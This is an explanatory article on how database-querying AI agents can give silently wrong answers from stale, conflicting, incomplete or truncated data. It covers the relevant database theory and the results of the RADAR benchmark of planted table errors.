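# How AI agents that query databases cope with stale, conflicting, incomplete and truncated data

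## How a language agent reads a database and how the data can mislead it

A data agent is a language model that answers questions or does tasks by using tools to query databases over several steps. For example, when an employee asks in ordinary English how much a product earned last month, the agent finds the relevant tables, queries them and replies with a figure. Without the agent, the employee would have to ask an analyst or write the query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

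Some company databases are outdated copies of others, some contradict each other, and most have blanks. Search tools often return only the first few matches. An analyst who has spent years at the company knows about many of these problems and works around them. A data agent usually starts without that knowledge, and its answer is just as fluent when the data are bad.

There are few good counts of how many companies use data agents, but some large companies depend on them. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe an agent that OpenAI's staff use through Slack, a web page or their coding tools. It works across 70,000 datasets on a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users, not all of whom may use the agent. Tang told VentureBeat that "almost every team in the company uses it." In the survey of 363 data professionals behind dbt Labs' *2026 State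 of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026), 71% worried about hallucinated or incorrect data reaching the people who rely on it, and poor data quality was the most commonly reported obstacle. dbt Labs sells software for preparing data, so it has some interest in the finding about data quality.

### The loop

A language model reads text and writes text. Everything else is the job of an ordinary program that runs around it, and the two work in a loop:

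1. The program gives the model the user's question, along with a description of each tool it may use.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format: the name of a tool and the details to fill in, such as a product and a month.
3. The program runs the call against the database and adds the text that comes back, the tool response, to the model's context. The context is all the text the model has to work from at that moment.
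4. The model reads the longer context and writes either another tool call or the final answer.

A simple question may take two or three rounds, and a hard one may take dozens. The model has access to the database only through the tool responses. If no response contains a particular record, the model can only guess that it exists.

The context also has a maximum size. In describing the loop of its coding agent Codex, OpenAI explains that every model has a context window, which limits the total amount of text it can read and write at once. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn can fill this window. A table with a million rows would never fit, so tool builders have good reason to limit how much each response returns.

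The loop gives the agent a chance to catch its own mistakes. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's agent investigates and tries again when an intermediate result looks wrong, for instance when a bad filter returns zero rows. This doesn't help when a wrong result looks plausible, such as ten rows where there should have been fourteen.

### SQL and fixed tools

Data agents come in two main designs. In one, the model writes SQL and the database runs it. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example question "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?" No document contains the answer. The agent has to work out which customer record "Acme Corp" refers to, check that the user may see it, pick the right tables, write a valid query, run it and put the result into words. The agent can make a mistake at any of these steps and still return a number.

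In the other design, the model uses a fixed set of tools that programmers wrote in advance, such as "search orders" or "look up customer", each with a few filters. It never writes database queries itself. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* that agents for customer service and sales often work this way, as do many of the tests for them. Their own Data Agent Benchmark has agents query the databases directly.

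The data faults that affect an agent depend on its design. An SQL agent can have the database add up all the matching rows and return one total, so a limit on the number of rows returned doesn't affect the result. But the agent then sees only the total, not the blanks or oddities in the underlying records. An agent with a search tool sees the records themselves, including the blanks, but perhaps only the first few.

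Many fixed tools, and some SQL ones, now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how a model's program asks an outside server to run a tool and how the server replies. MCP leaves the contents of the reply largely to the tool's developer.

Search tools commonly limit how many records one response may hold and return the rest in further pages, which is called pagination. To get the next page, the agent must send back a cursor, a marker for the place where the last page stopped. HubSpot, whose software keeps companies' customer records, returns 10 records per search by default and at most 200, and includes a cursor only if more remain. The payments company Stripe also defaults to 10, and its *Pagination* page documents a field called "has_more" that is true if more records remain and false otherwise. The model must decide whether to request the remaining records,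 and it sees the cursor or field only if the tool connecting it to HubSpot or Stripe was written to pass that information on.

Sort order can also make the first page unrepresentative. HubSpot's plain text search puts the oldest records first by default, while Stripe's lists start with the newest. An agent that stops after one page will describe old customers from HubSpot and recent payments from Stripe.

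### Four faults and where they come from

Stale data are records that were once right but no longer match the world. They usually come from copying. Heavy analysis would slow down the database that takes orders, so companies copy it, typically overnight, into a separate database for analysis. A refund made at nine in the morning is then missing from the copy until the next overnight update. Search indexes also lag briefly, and new and updated records can take a few moments to appear in HubSpot's results. An agent may not notice stale data, because a table need not show how old its contents are. Xu and colleagues found that assumptions about freshness are in the program code that builds each table and "never surface in SQL or metadata", so they had a model read the code. An agent's saved answers can also go stale. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, describes an agent that counts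 the accounts linked to a suspect account. The company corrects the underlying data on March 10, but the old count still ends up in a fraud report.

Two or more records conflict when they cannot all be true of the same thing at the same time. Large companies run several systems of record. Sales, billing and the warehouse each keep their own official version of a customer or an order, and nobody fully reconciles them. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of organizations kept data in separate silos. They also learned from interviews with six companies building data agents that different databases write the same thing's identifier differently. For example, a book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another. An agent therefore has to work out that two records describe the same book before it can notice that they disagree.

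Some tables appear to conflict only because they cover different data. One OpenAI employee complained of many similar tables, some of which include logged-out users while others leave them out. Two such tables will give different user counts, and both counts can be right. To tell this apart from a real contradiction, the agent needs to know what each table is supposed to contain, and often it has nobody to ask. In the dbt Labs survey, 41% of respondents named unclear data ownership as a problem.

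Data is incomplete when values or whole records that should exist are missing from the source. Values are often missing because a field is optional. If a form lets clerks save an order without an amount, some will. Whole records go missing when the software that should write them fails. This is harder to spot because the data looks the same as if the events had never happened. At OpenAI, a logging problem that began on November 13, 2025 led to an undercount of how often people used ChatGPT's connectors, and the charts showed usage dipping in December. When asked about the dip, the company's agent correctly attributed it to the logging problem. The agent had access to internal documents as well as the tables. With the usage table alone, the dip would have looked like a loss of interest.

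Data are truncated when the source holds the records but a tool response leaves some out because of a limit on its length or on the number of records. In Zhang's example, the query matches 343 accounts and the tool delivers 100. Another tool call may fetch the other 243, but when data are incomplete because nobody entered an amount, no query will recover it.

### Why there is no error message

Software reports an error when it cannot carry out a request, but it can carry out requests on stale, conflicting, incomplete or truncated data. The database reads an outdated copy correctly. It checks each table against that table's own rules, which do not cover a second table in another department's system. SQL's sum function skips blank values by design, and ten records are a valid response from a tool with a limit of ten. The result is a silent failure, a wrong answer with no error or warning.

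Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP standard that governs tool calls, defines two kinds of error, and neither covers old, contradictory or partial data. Protocol errors cover invalid requests, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, and server errors. Tool execution errors cover failures while the tool runs, such as a date in the wrong format, and the server flags them so that the model can correct itself and retry. Results also carry a field set to "complete", but this only means that the server needs no further input to finish the call, and the standard's own examples include it in the result of a failed call.

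The standard also does not provide pagination for the results of tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) lists four operations that can return results in pages, and all four list what a server offers, such as its tools or ready-made prompts. A careful builder will add a total or a cursor to a tool's response, but the standard does not require it.

A related problem arises when the data are fine but the server misreads the query. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran searches on commercial data services. One people-search service returned 28,417 matches for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size, but none when the search used "vice_president" instead. When the size range had a hyphen where the service expected a comma, the service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 matches. All three responses carried the standard web code for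 success.

The team then sent deliberately malformed values to services from 27 vendors. When a service's published description stated the allowed values in a form that software could check, all 111 calls returned a proper error. When the description gave the rule only in prose, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. Stale data is likely to go unreported for the same reason, because hardly anyone writes a checkable rule such as "this table must be less than an hour old".

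Agents coped badly when queries failed silently. Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary tasks, and 94 runs ended with zero rows because the model had used a reasonable word that the service did not recognize. The model tried another value in 11 of those runs but never found the records. In 41% of the runs the agent told the user, in effect, that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Most answers included some hedging. These rates do not measure how often agents fail in general, because the tasks targeted a known trap and the team reached the services through one intermediary, with which the authors are affiliated. The runs do show that a model can encounter a silent failure with almost no information about what went wrong.

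An SQL agent's query can also run without error and return the wrong answer. Dutta and Moharir (2026) write in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* that silent failures "look like normal completions". They had a small Claude model write SQL for 100 questions from a public test set, using three styles of prompt. Between 82% and 84% of the queries ran without error, but only 20% to 24% gave the right answer. Part of that gap is probably due to errors in the test set, since Ma and colleagues report annotation errors in about half of it. Even if half of the answers marked wrong were right, running without error would still be weak evidence that a query's result is correct.

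A better model will write better SQL and pay more attention to blank fields. But Zhang argues, convincingly, that no model can supply a fact the interface left out. If the response contains 100 rows and no total, even a more intelligent model can't tell from it that the total is 343.

### Fourteen orders

An example shows how the faults combine. A shop took 14 orders for a product in November, each for 100 dollars, and refunded one of them this morning, so net revenue is 1,300 dollars. A manager asks the shop's data agent for the figure.

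The agent calls the order search with the product and the month. The tool returns at most ten orders, so it leaves out the other four without any notice. Two of the ten have no amount. The agent then checks the dates against the billing table, where one order dated November in the orders table has a December date because the billing system filled in the day the invoice went out. The agent wrongly assigns this order to December and drops it. Finally, it checks for refunds in last night's copy of the data, which contains none. Seven orders with an amount are left, including the refunded one, and the agent reports net revenue of 700 dollars.

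| Fault | What went wrong | Effect on the total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Four orders never reached the agent | −400 |
| Incomplete | Two orders had no amount, and the sum skipped them | −200 |
| Conflicting | The agent trusted the wrong date and dropped a November order | −100 |
| Stale | The refund was not yet in the copy, so a refunded order counted in full | +100 |
| All four | 1,300 became 700 | −600 |

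The answer is a little over half the true figure, but it looks normal, and a manager who checked the arithmetic would find that seven orders at 100 dollars do make 700 dollars.

One of the errors has the opposite sign from the rest, so fixing another error can make the answer worse. If the shop fixes only the stale copy, the agent reads the refund, subtracts it and reports 600, which is further from the truth than before. Errors can also cancel completely. With only the date conflict and the late refund, the agent would have reported exactly 1,300, and anyone who graded the answer alone would have marked it correct. Outside this toy example, roughly half of the correct answers in Dutta and Moharir's test came from queries that failed the authors' checks on the computation.

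An SQL agent would have made a different error. Suppose it had the database add up the amounts for all the November orders, using the month from the billing table, and there were no faults beyond those already described. No row limit would have affected the sum, and the answer would have been 1,100. That is closer to the correct total, but the agent would have seen only a single number, with no sign that two of the orders had no amount.

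The agent with the search tool had more clues, though some problems were easier to detect than others. The response showed two blank amounts, which the agent could have looked up elsewhere or at least mentioned. It also contained exactly ten results, the tool's limit, so the agent should have considered that there might be more. The agent could see the date conflict only because it checked a second table, and that check did harm, because the answer would otherwise have been 800. No record the agent could reach contained any sign of the refund. The agent could have learned that this morning's refunds were missing only from the time of the last copy, which a table does not necessarily include.

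## What can be concluded from missing, contradictory or outdated records

Only some of the shop's errors were avoidable. If the agent had known that every order cost 100 dollars, it could have filled in the two blank amounts, but it could not have inferred this morning's refund from last night's copy. Database researchers have studied which questions faulty data can still answer since the 1970s, and most of their results rest on one test. The test is whether a question has the same answer in every situation that fits both the records and the rules the data must obey, such as "no order has a negative amount". If it does, that answer is safe despite the faults in the data, and if it doesn't, the agent can't determine the answer from the records and rules alone.

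### Closed and open worlds

If an agent searches for refunds on an order and finds none, either the shop never refunded the order or nobody recorded the refund. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) names two ways to interpret a missing record. Under the closed world assumption, anything that does not follow from the database is false, while under the open world assumption it is unknown.

Reiter's example has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and a table showing that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If a user asks who does not teach B, the answer on the closed-world reading is c and d. On the open-world reading the answer is nobody, because the table doesn't rule out that c or d teaches B. To get c and d on the open-world reading, somebody would have to enter eight negative facts alongside the four positive ones. In most databases, the negative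 facts would far outnumber the positive ones.

The closed world assumption treats any fact missing from a database as false. This saves a lot of work, and Reiter thought it justified in most applications. An airline's database, for example, lists all its flights, so a flight that is not there does not exist. But the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain", as Reiter put it. If a clerk forgot to enter a flight, the conclusion that it does not exist is wrong, and nothing in the table shows the error.

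The closed-world assumption can even lead to a contradiction. Suppose a database records that a parcel is in Boston or Vancouver, but not which. This doesn't prove that the parcel is in Boston, so under the assumption it isn't there. The same reasoning rules out Vancouver, which contradicts the record that the parcel is in one of the two cities. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up of plain facts and simple if-then rules, a category that includes ordinary tables.

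SQL makes the closed world assumption about rows, so a count returns zero, not "unknown", when no rows match. An agent makes the same assumption when it gets zero rows and tells the user that no such people exist, as many agents did in Li and colleagues' people-search test.

### Blank values

SQL marks a blank value with NULL. Nutt and Razniewski (2012), in *Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases*, point out that a NULL can mean either that no value exists or that the value exists but is not recorded. In their example of a school database, a blank class means the student learns at home and has no class, while a student's home town may be blank because the secretary has not entered it yet.

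When a query compares a NULL with anything, the result is "unknown", a third truth value alongside true and false. A filter keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. If a table has three orders with amounts of 100, 200 and NULL, a query for orders "under 150, or 150 and over" returns only the first two, although the third must meet the condition whatever its amount. A NULL can also make a query return no rows, as happens when an agent uses SQL's NOT IN to find orders that are not in the list of refunds and one refund has a NULL order number.

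What should a query return instead? Imieliński and Lipski, in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (1984), treat a table with blanks as standing for a whole set of complete tables, one for each way of filling in the blanks. An answer is certain if the query returns it for every one of those tables. For a query Q and a table T with blanks:

certain answers = ⋂ Q(r), over every completion r of T

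In one example, a table lists Smith as supplying an unknown quantity of nails and Jones as supplying 40,000 nuts. If someone asks who supplies more than 10,000 of anything, Jones is a certain answer and Smith is only a possible one.

Imieliński and Lipski want a method of answering queries to be safe, so that it never yields a wrong conclusion, and complete, so that it yields every valid one. SQL's filters are not complete, since they dropped the third order. The authors worked with queries that filter and combine rows, but the same test applies to sums and averages, and there SQL is not safe either. Suppose that all three orders have an amount, that no amount is negative and that no orders are missing:

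| Question | What the data settle | What SQL returns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the total at least 250? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the total? | At least 300 | 300 |
| What is the average? | At least 100, with no upper limit | 150 |

SQL gets 150 by dividing 300 by the two amounts it has. This is the true average only if the missing amount is exactly 150. If it is zero, the average is 100, and if it is 3,000, the average is 1,100. The total is less misleading because 300 is a correct lower bound. A rule that the shop sells nothing for more than 500 dollars would let the agent narrow the total to between 300 and 800 and the average to between 100 and about 267.

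An SQL agent can easily check for this problem by comparing the number of rows, here 3, with the number of filled-in values in the column, here 2. But the agent still has to know why the value is blank. If the customer canceled the third order before anyone set a price, no amount is missing, and 150 is the correct average for the orders that have amounts.

Nutt and Razniewski give an example in which the right answer to a query depends on why a value is blank. The query is for classes whose form teacher is also form teacher of an arts class. Class 1a is an arts class, and its form teacher field is blank. It belongs in the answer if it has a form teacher whose name nobody entered, whoever that teacher is, but not if it has no form teacher. SQL leaves it out in both cases. Nutt and Razniewski show that a database containing both kinds of blank must mark them differently before anyone can work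 out whether an answer is complete.

### Rows nobody entered

A missing row is harder to notice than a blank field because nothing in the table marks its absence. Razniewski (2014), in *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, gives an invented example. Two weeks after the end of the school year, a school administrator checks how many pupils got an A in math and finds that the number has dropped by 37% in middle schools. The administrator suspects a new teaching method, and an assistant starts calling schools, all of which report normal results. Then the database administrator writes back, "forget those figures, we don't have the data yet." The example is based on a real problem in the Italian province of Bolzano, where schools submit their data to a central database by several routes and some are usually late.

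Razniewski observes that looking at the data does little to reveal missing rows. Contradictions are visible in the records themselves, but detecting missing rows requires either a more complete source or separate information about what the database covers.

Motro (1986), in *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, proposed storing statements about which parts of a database are complete. Motro objected that people apply the closed world assumption to a whole database, when it is usually true only of some parts. A music database might contain every recording on the CBS label and every recording of a French composer's work, but only some of the rest. If the database stores those two statements, a program can compare each query with them. A query for CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth is entirely covered by the first statement, so its answer is complete. A query for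 recordings of operas is not entirely covered by either, but the part of its answer that lists operas by French composers is complete.

Motro notes that if a query falls within a complete part of the database and returns nothing, the system can tell the user with authority that no such data exist. Outside the complete parts, an empty answer means only that the database has no matching record.

Nutt and Razniewski define completeness precisely by comparing two databases. The ideal database contains every fact that holds in reality, and the available one contains what people actually entered. A query is complete if it returns the same answer on both. Nobody has the ideal database, so the two answers can't be compared directly, but people often know that parts of some tables are complete. In the school district, for example, staff can keep track of which schools have sent in their grades. Statements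 that parts of tables are complete guarantee a complete answer if the query is complete for every pair of ideal and available databases in which those statements are true.

A completeness statement can also cover only some of a table's columns. Suppose a shop knows that its order table has the number and date of every November order, though some amounts may be blank. An agent can then count the November orders correctly, but it cannot total their amounts. A query that combines tables needs the relevant rows from each one. For example, a student table may list every student in an arts class, but a query for arts students also uses the class table to identify the arts classes. If an arts class is missing from that table, the query can miss its students.

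Sometimes a query's answer is complete even though the tables behind it are not. Fan and Geerts (2010), in *Relative Information Completeness*, study databases that have gaps but come with a complete reference list. Say a company has a full list of customers but has lost some orders. If a query for the Leeds customers who ordered this year already returns every Leeds customer on the list, the lost orders cannot add another name.

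### Records that contradict each other

Now suppose the shop's database has two rows for the same order, and that the shop has a rule that each order has one row and one amount:

| Order | Customer | Amount (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Acme | 100 |
| 17 | Acme | 120 |

*Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) defines which answers one can still rely on when rows conflict. A repair is a version of the database that obeys the rules and differs from the original as little as possible. A consistent answer is one that the query returns on every repair. Here there are two repairs, one with the 100-dollar row and one with the 120-dollar row. In both, Acme placed order 17 and the amount was at least 100 dollars, so those answers are consistent. The exact amount has no consistent answer because it differs between the repairs.

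SQL returns a total of 220 and an average of 110, which is worse than leaving the amount undetermined, because neither figure is correct in either repair. An agent that sees the rows and picks the first gets a possible answer, but it is guessing. If it knew that the billing system overrides the sales system and that the 120 came from billing, it could discard the other repair and answer 120.

Checking the repairs one by one soon becomes impractical, because if thirty orders have two conflicting rows each, there are more than a billion possible repairs. Arenas and colleagues instead rewrite the query so that running it on the contradictory database returns only consistent answers. They proved that this works for some classes of rules and queries.

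A consistent answer can still be false. If Acme really paid 90 dollars, both rows are wrong, and so is the conclusion that the amount was at least 100. The method assumes that the truth is close to what the database contains, but closeness can be measured in more than one way. Bertossi's *Database Repairing and Consistent Query Answering* discusses several definitions of a repair, and an answer that is consistent under one may not be consistent under another.

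### Which value is current

When records are outdated, every value may have been correct at some time, and the problem is to find the one that is correct now. *Determining the Currency of Data* (Fan, Geerts and Wijsen, 2012) cites an estimate that 2% of the records in a customer file go out of date each month, which is 10,000 records a month in a file of 500,000 customers.

When records conflict, choosing the one with the newest timestamp can give an outdated value, because a timestamp often shows when a record was written rather than when its value was true. Suppose payroll enters Mary's new salary of 80,000 on March 3, and on March 5 a program copies an old record with a salary of 50,000 from another system and stamps it with that day's date. The old salary now has the newest timestamp. Timestamps also usually apply to a whole row, so if a clerk corrects Mary's phone number today, the row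 gets today's date even if the address is two years old.

Even within one database, the order of timestamps can differ from the order of changes. Jensen and Lomet explain in *Transaction Timestamping in (Temporal) Databases* that a program may ask for the current time in the middle of a series of changes, so the database has to choose a timestamp before it has settled which series comes first. Suppose one program gets the time 9:00, then a second gets 9:01, changes a price and finishes before the first program overwrites that price. Unless the database prevents this, the current price will have an earlier timestamp than the one it replaced.

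Fan and colleagues show how to find the current values in records without timestamps, using rules about how those values change. Their example has three undated records for an employee called Mary, two with a salary of 50,000 and one with 80,000. If the company never cuts salaries, 80,000 is the current one. Another rule is that marital status can change from single to married but not back, so "married" is Mary's current status. If the record with the most current status also has the most current last name, her current last name is Dupont. If the record with the newest salary also has the newest address, her current address is 6 Main St.

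These rules order the values in each column separately, because one row may have the newest address while another has the newest salary. In one example, the correct current record takes four values from one row and the salary from another, so no method that picks a single row could produce it.

The rules often fix only part of the order. Fan and colleagues then consider every complete order that the rules allow, and call an answer certain if it is the same in all of them. In one example, two rows could hold a department's current budget, and nothing shows which is newer. But both give 6,000,000, so the answer is certain.

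These rules find the most current value only among the records in the database. If Mary got a raise this morning and nobody has entered it, the rules still give her salary as 80,000. The paper therefore also defines when a database has copied enough from another source to answer a query. It has copied enough if copying more values from that source could not change the certain answers. Deciding this is computationally hard in general, as are most of the problems in the paper, though the paper also identifies easier special cases.

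### Repair the answer, fetch more evidence or abstain

An agent can use the same test to decide how to handle a fault. If the answer is the same in every possible situation, the agent can repair its answer from the data it already has. If the answers differ but another available source could rule some of them out, it should fetch more evidence. If no such source is available, it should abstain and say what is missing.

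The shop's 14 orders call for all of these responses. The agent can repair the two blank amounts if it knows that the product cost 100 dollars all month, and the date conflict if it knows that revenue is counted in the month of the order. It should fetch the four orders that the search left out, since they are still in the source. It should query the live database for today's refunds. If it cannot access that database, it should decline to give current net revenue, but it can still report 1,400 dollars as of last night, because the copy is sufficient to establish that figure.

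An agent that declines to give an exact figure can still say something useful. If the amounts are 100, 200 and NULL, "at least 300" may be all a manager needs. People also use estimates. For instance, officials in Bolzano who assign teachers before all the enrollment figures have arrived use the previous year's figures. Theories of certain answers can't be used to judge how good such an estimate is, because they separate what must be true from what may be true without assigning probabilities. An agent can still give an estimate if it labels it as one, although such an answer is harder to score than a plain refusal.

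The larger difficulty is that the theory assumes the rules are known, while an agent often has to guess them. "At least 250" was certain only because no amount could be negative. If a company records refunds as negative amounts in the order table, as some do, the blank could be −200 and the total 100. The two rows for order 17 could be installments, in which case there is no contradiction and 220 is the right total, and Mary could have taken a pay cut.

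A database stores the rules it enforces, so an agent can look them up. A declared ban on negative amounts would settle the question about the total. But a database rejects any row that breaks a rule it enforces, so contradictions mostly turn up where nobody declared a rule, often between two systems. To repair them, the agent has to infer a rule from column names, a few sample rows and general knowledge of how companies work. Assuming a rule that does not hold will make a wrong answer look certain, but an agent that assumes too little can hardly answer anything. For example, it could not confirm any total without knowing whether rows are missing or amounts can be negative.

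## Experiments that plant errors in tables

An agent that has to guess the rules behind its data will sometimes guess wrong. To measure how often, researchers need faulty data with known right answers, which company databases seldom provide. Some researchers therefore add errors to a clean table. Because they know what they changed, they can compute the right answer. They can also test the model on the clean table to check whether it can do the task without the errors.

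Planting faults also guards against memorization. If a well-known public table was in a model's training data, the model may recall facts about it instead of analyzing it. *SleuthBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can identify what is wrong with a table, uses planted patterns because an agent can't find them from memory.

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops this method in detail. The team, mostly at Google, tested nine models, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash twice because they ran it with and without extended thinking.

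### How RADAR works

Twelve data scientists collected public tables on subjects such as taxi rides, nurses' pay and Olympic medals. They cleaned the tables by hand and wrote questions about them, which gave 53 tasks based on 27 tables. For each question Q, experts then wrote a program f that computes the answer, along with programs that damage the table, 260 of them in all. Each damaging program takes the clean table T and produces two others:

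- T_p is the damaged table, which the model sees.
- T_r is the repaired table. It has the correct value wherever the rest of the damaged table reveals it, and it leaves out the rows that nobody could repair.

The correct answer is f(Q, T_r), the result of running f for question Q on the repaired table T_r. The model sees only the damaged table, T_p, and passes if it gives that answer. The repaired table can differ from the original because some damage permanently destroys information. Each program that plants errors damages at most 10% of the rows, and running f on the damaged table must give a wrong answer or an error.

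There are five kinds of damage:

1. Missing data are cells that the program has emptied.
2. Bad values are obvious placeholders or mistakes, such as −1, 9999 or "TEST". *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), a test of how well models prepare data, plants −1 and "Unknown" as disguised blanks.
3. Outliers are implausible extremes, such as a resting heart rate of 220.
4. Inconsistent formatting means writing the same value in different ways, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22".
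5. Inconsistent logic means that cells contradict each other, such as an end time before its start time.

RADAR includes incomplete data, in the form of missing data, and conflicting data, in the form of inconsistent logic within one table. It does not include stale copies or truncated responses.

The team varied the tables' length and number of columns to produce 2,980 instances. The main results come from 313 of them (53 clean and 260 damaged), each with ten columns and about 8,000 tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.

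Each model worked in two ways. With direct prompting, it read the table and answered in one turn, without running code. As a code agent, it could also run Python programs on the table, for up to five steps. In both cases the prompt contained the whole table. Only the final answer counted, and it had to match exactly, except that decimals could be off by one in the last digit.

The models had instructions to look for all five kinds of damage, with examples of each. They were to correct flawed values where the table made this reasonable, and otherwise to "discard the row". The scores therefore measure how well models do after a detailed warning. An employee who asks for last month's revenue gives no such warning, so an agent would probably catch fewer faults.

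### Taxi rides

One RADAR question asks for the average charge per mile in a table of New York taxi rides, and explains that the total charge is calculated from other columns, such as the fare, tax and tip. The table has 171 rides, so the program can damage at most 17. Here are three of the undamaged rides:

| Ride | Total (dollars) | Miles | Dollars per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.80 | 3.88 | 4.07 |
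| 2 | 9.80 | 1.53 | 6.41 |
| 3 | 12.36 | 0.70 | 17.66 |

Their average is 9.38 dollars per mile. The total for ride 2 consists of a fare of 8.00, a tax of 0.50, a surcharge of 0.30 and a tip of 1.00. The next table shows invented damage of each kind to that ride, assuming that careless code skips any cell it can't read as a number:

| Damage to ride 2 | Repair | Careless answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
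| Missing: the total is blank | Add up the charges | 10.86 | 9.38 |
| Bad value: the distance is −1 | Drop the ride | 3.98 | 10.86 |
| Outlier: the distance is 1,530 miles | Drop the ride | 7.25 | 10.86 |
| Formatting: the total is "9.80 USD" | Remove the text | 10.86 | 9.38 |
| Logic: the total is 19.80 | Add up the charges | 11.56 | 9.38 |

An agent can work out a ride's missing total from the other columns, but it can't recover the exact distance from the table. It should therefore fill in a blank total but drop a ride with a bad distance. An agent that always drops bad rows, or always tries to fill in a value, will pass only some of these tests.

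### What the models scored

With code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but only about half with missing data and 41.1% with contradictions. The table shows it alongside four of the other models, all with code, as percentages of right answers:

| Model | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
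| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |

Different models did best on different kinds of damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than o4-mini with missing data, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on contradictions, though it got more than half of them wrong. Small differences between scores mean little, because each score is based on about 50 tables, so a single table changes it by about two points.

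A high score on clean tables was a poor predictor of performance on damaged ones. GPT-4.1 nearly matched o4-mini on clean tables but scored well below it on most kinds of damage.

### What code does and doesn't help with

Many models couldn't do the arithmetic without code. GPT-4.1 got 98.1% of the clean tables right with code and 17.0% without it. When it tried the clean taxi table without code, it worked out the charge per mile for ten of the 171 rides and got an average of 6.80. After "considering the overall distribution", it then guessed 7.13, which looks as precise as a calculated answer.

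Stronger models could do the sums by writing out the arithmetic, but this took a lot of text. In one successful attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to average the age gaps of film couples in which the man was at least 15 years older. It identified five impossible gaps, such as 105 years for two actors born in 1912 and 1931, and recalculated them from the birth years. It then added up 53 gaps and got 1,126, added them again and got 1,112, and used the second total, which was right.

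Gu and colleagues found that models without code tended to go through tables row by row, so they wrote more as the number of rows grew. This is why the models' accuracy fell steadily with table size and was close to zero at 16,000 tokens. At the same number of tokens, they did better on wide tables, which have fewer rows. With code, accuracy hardly changed with size, because the same command can add up ten rows or a thousand.

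Code helped much less with some kinds of damage. With it, o4-mini solved only one more of the 53 tables with missing data, and two fewer of the tables with bad values. A program runs only the checks the model writes into it. Routine commands that convert text to numbers, drop blanks or list the largest values will expose many formatting problems and outliers, and o4-mini did well on both. Finding a contradiction usually requires a check written for that particular table.

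In one table of long-distance races, a runner started at 8:00 and took 25 hours, 31 minutes and 15 seconds. The runner finished at 9:31:15 the next morning, but the damaged table gives 21:31:15. The question was how many runners finished between midnight and noon. OpenAI's o3-mini, working without code, used the incorrect finish time and left this runner out. A program that counted morning finishes would have made the same mistake. To catch it, the model would first have to decide to compare the listed finish time with the start time plus the duration.

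Routine cleaning can also remove good data. On a clean table of an object's movements, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code calculated the speeds and discarded the statistical outliers before averaging. The outliers were genuine, so the answer was wrong. The warning in the prompt may have encouraged this. If so, it lowered some models' scores on clean tables while helping them on damaged ones.

### Dropping a row or deriving the value

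Gu and colleagues also split the damaged tables by the repair they needed, leaving out the formatting problems. In 105 of them the model had to drop rows, and in 102 it had to derive a value from other cells. These are the percentages of right answers for four models:

| Model | Drop, no code | Derive, no code | Drop, with code | Derive, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49.0 | 47.6 | 67.6 | 44.8 |
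| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.5 | 22.9 | 66.7 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1 | 50.5 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| o3-mini | 25.8 | 31.4 | 37.3 | 35.6 |

Without code, neither dropping rows with blanks nor deriving the missing values was consistently harder. Code helped every model more with dropping than with deriving, and o4-mini got slightly worse at deriving when it used code. Code probably helped more with dropping because one short command removes every row with a blank, whereas to derive a value the model has to work out how the columns or rows are related.

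A model can detect a fault and still replace it with the wrong value. In a table of Olympic medalists, GPT-4.1 found three gold medalists with an age of −1. It replaced each age with the athlete's average age across their other gold medals, even though other rows gave the athletes' exact ages at the same Games. The final average of 24.47 looked normal.

For a company, an agent's habit of dropping rows is a particular risk with totals, as the shop's two blank amounts showed.

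### What RADAR leaves out

Each damaged table has only one kind of fault. Real data can have several, and their effects can partly cancel, as in the shop's 14 orders. RADAR also accepts only one repair per table, which makes grading objective but excludes cases where careful analysts would disagree.

Some of the answers that RADAR counts as correct are correct only by convention. If a ride's distance is lost, the true average over all rides is not a "certain answer", as the theory of incomplete databases uses the term. RADAR accepts the average of the remaining rides, and its instructions tell the model to calculate it that way. An agent that gives the same number with a caveat gets no extra credit. DiscRun-Bench, a separate benchmark, tests whether agents report such problems.

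RADAR differs most from a data agent's usual work in that it gives the model the whole table. The model doesn't have to find the right table, write a query or notice that a search tool left out some rows, and it can't consult a second source. RADAR therefore tests only one part of the job, and its scores don't measure how often agents make errors when they query a company's database.

### Newer models on the same tables

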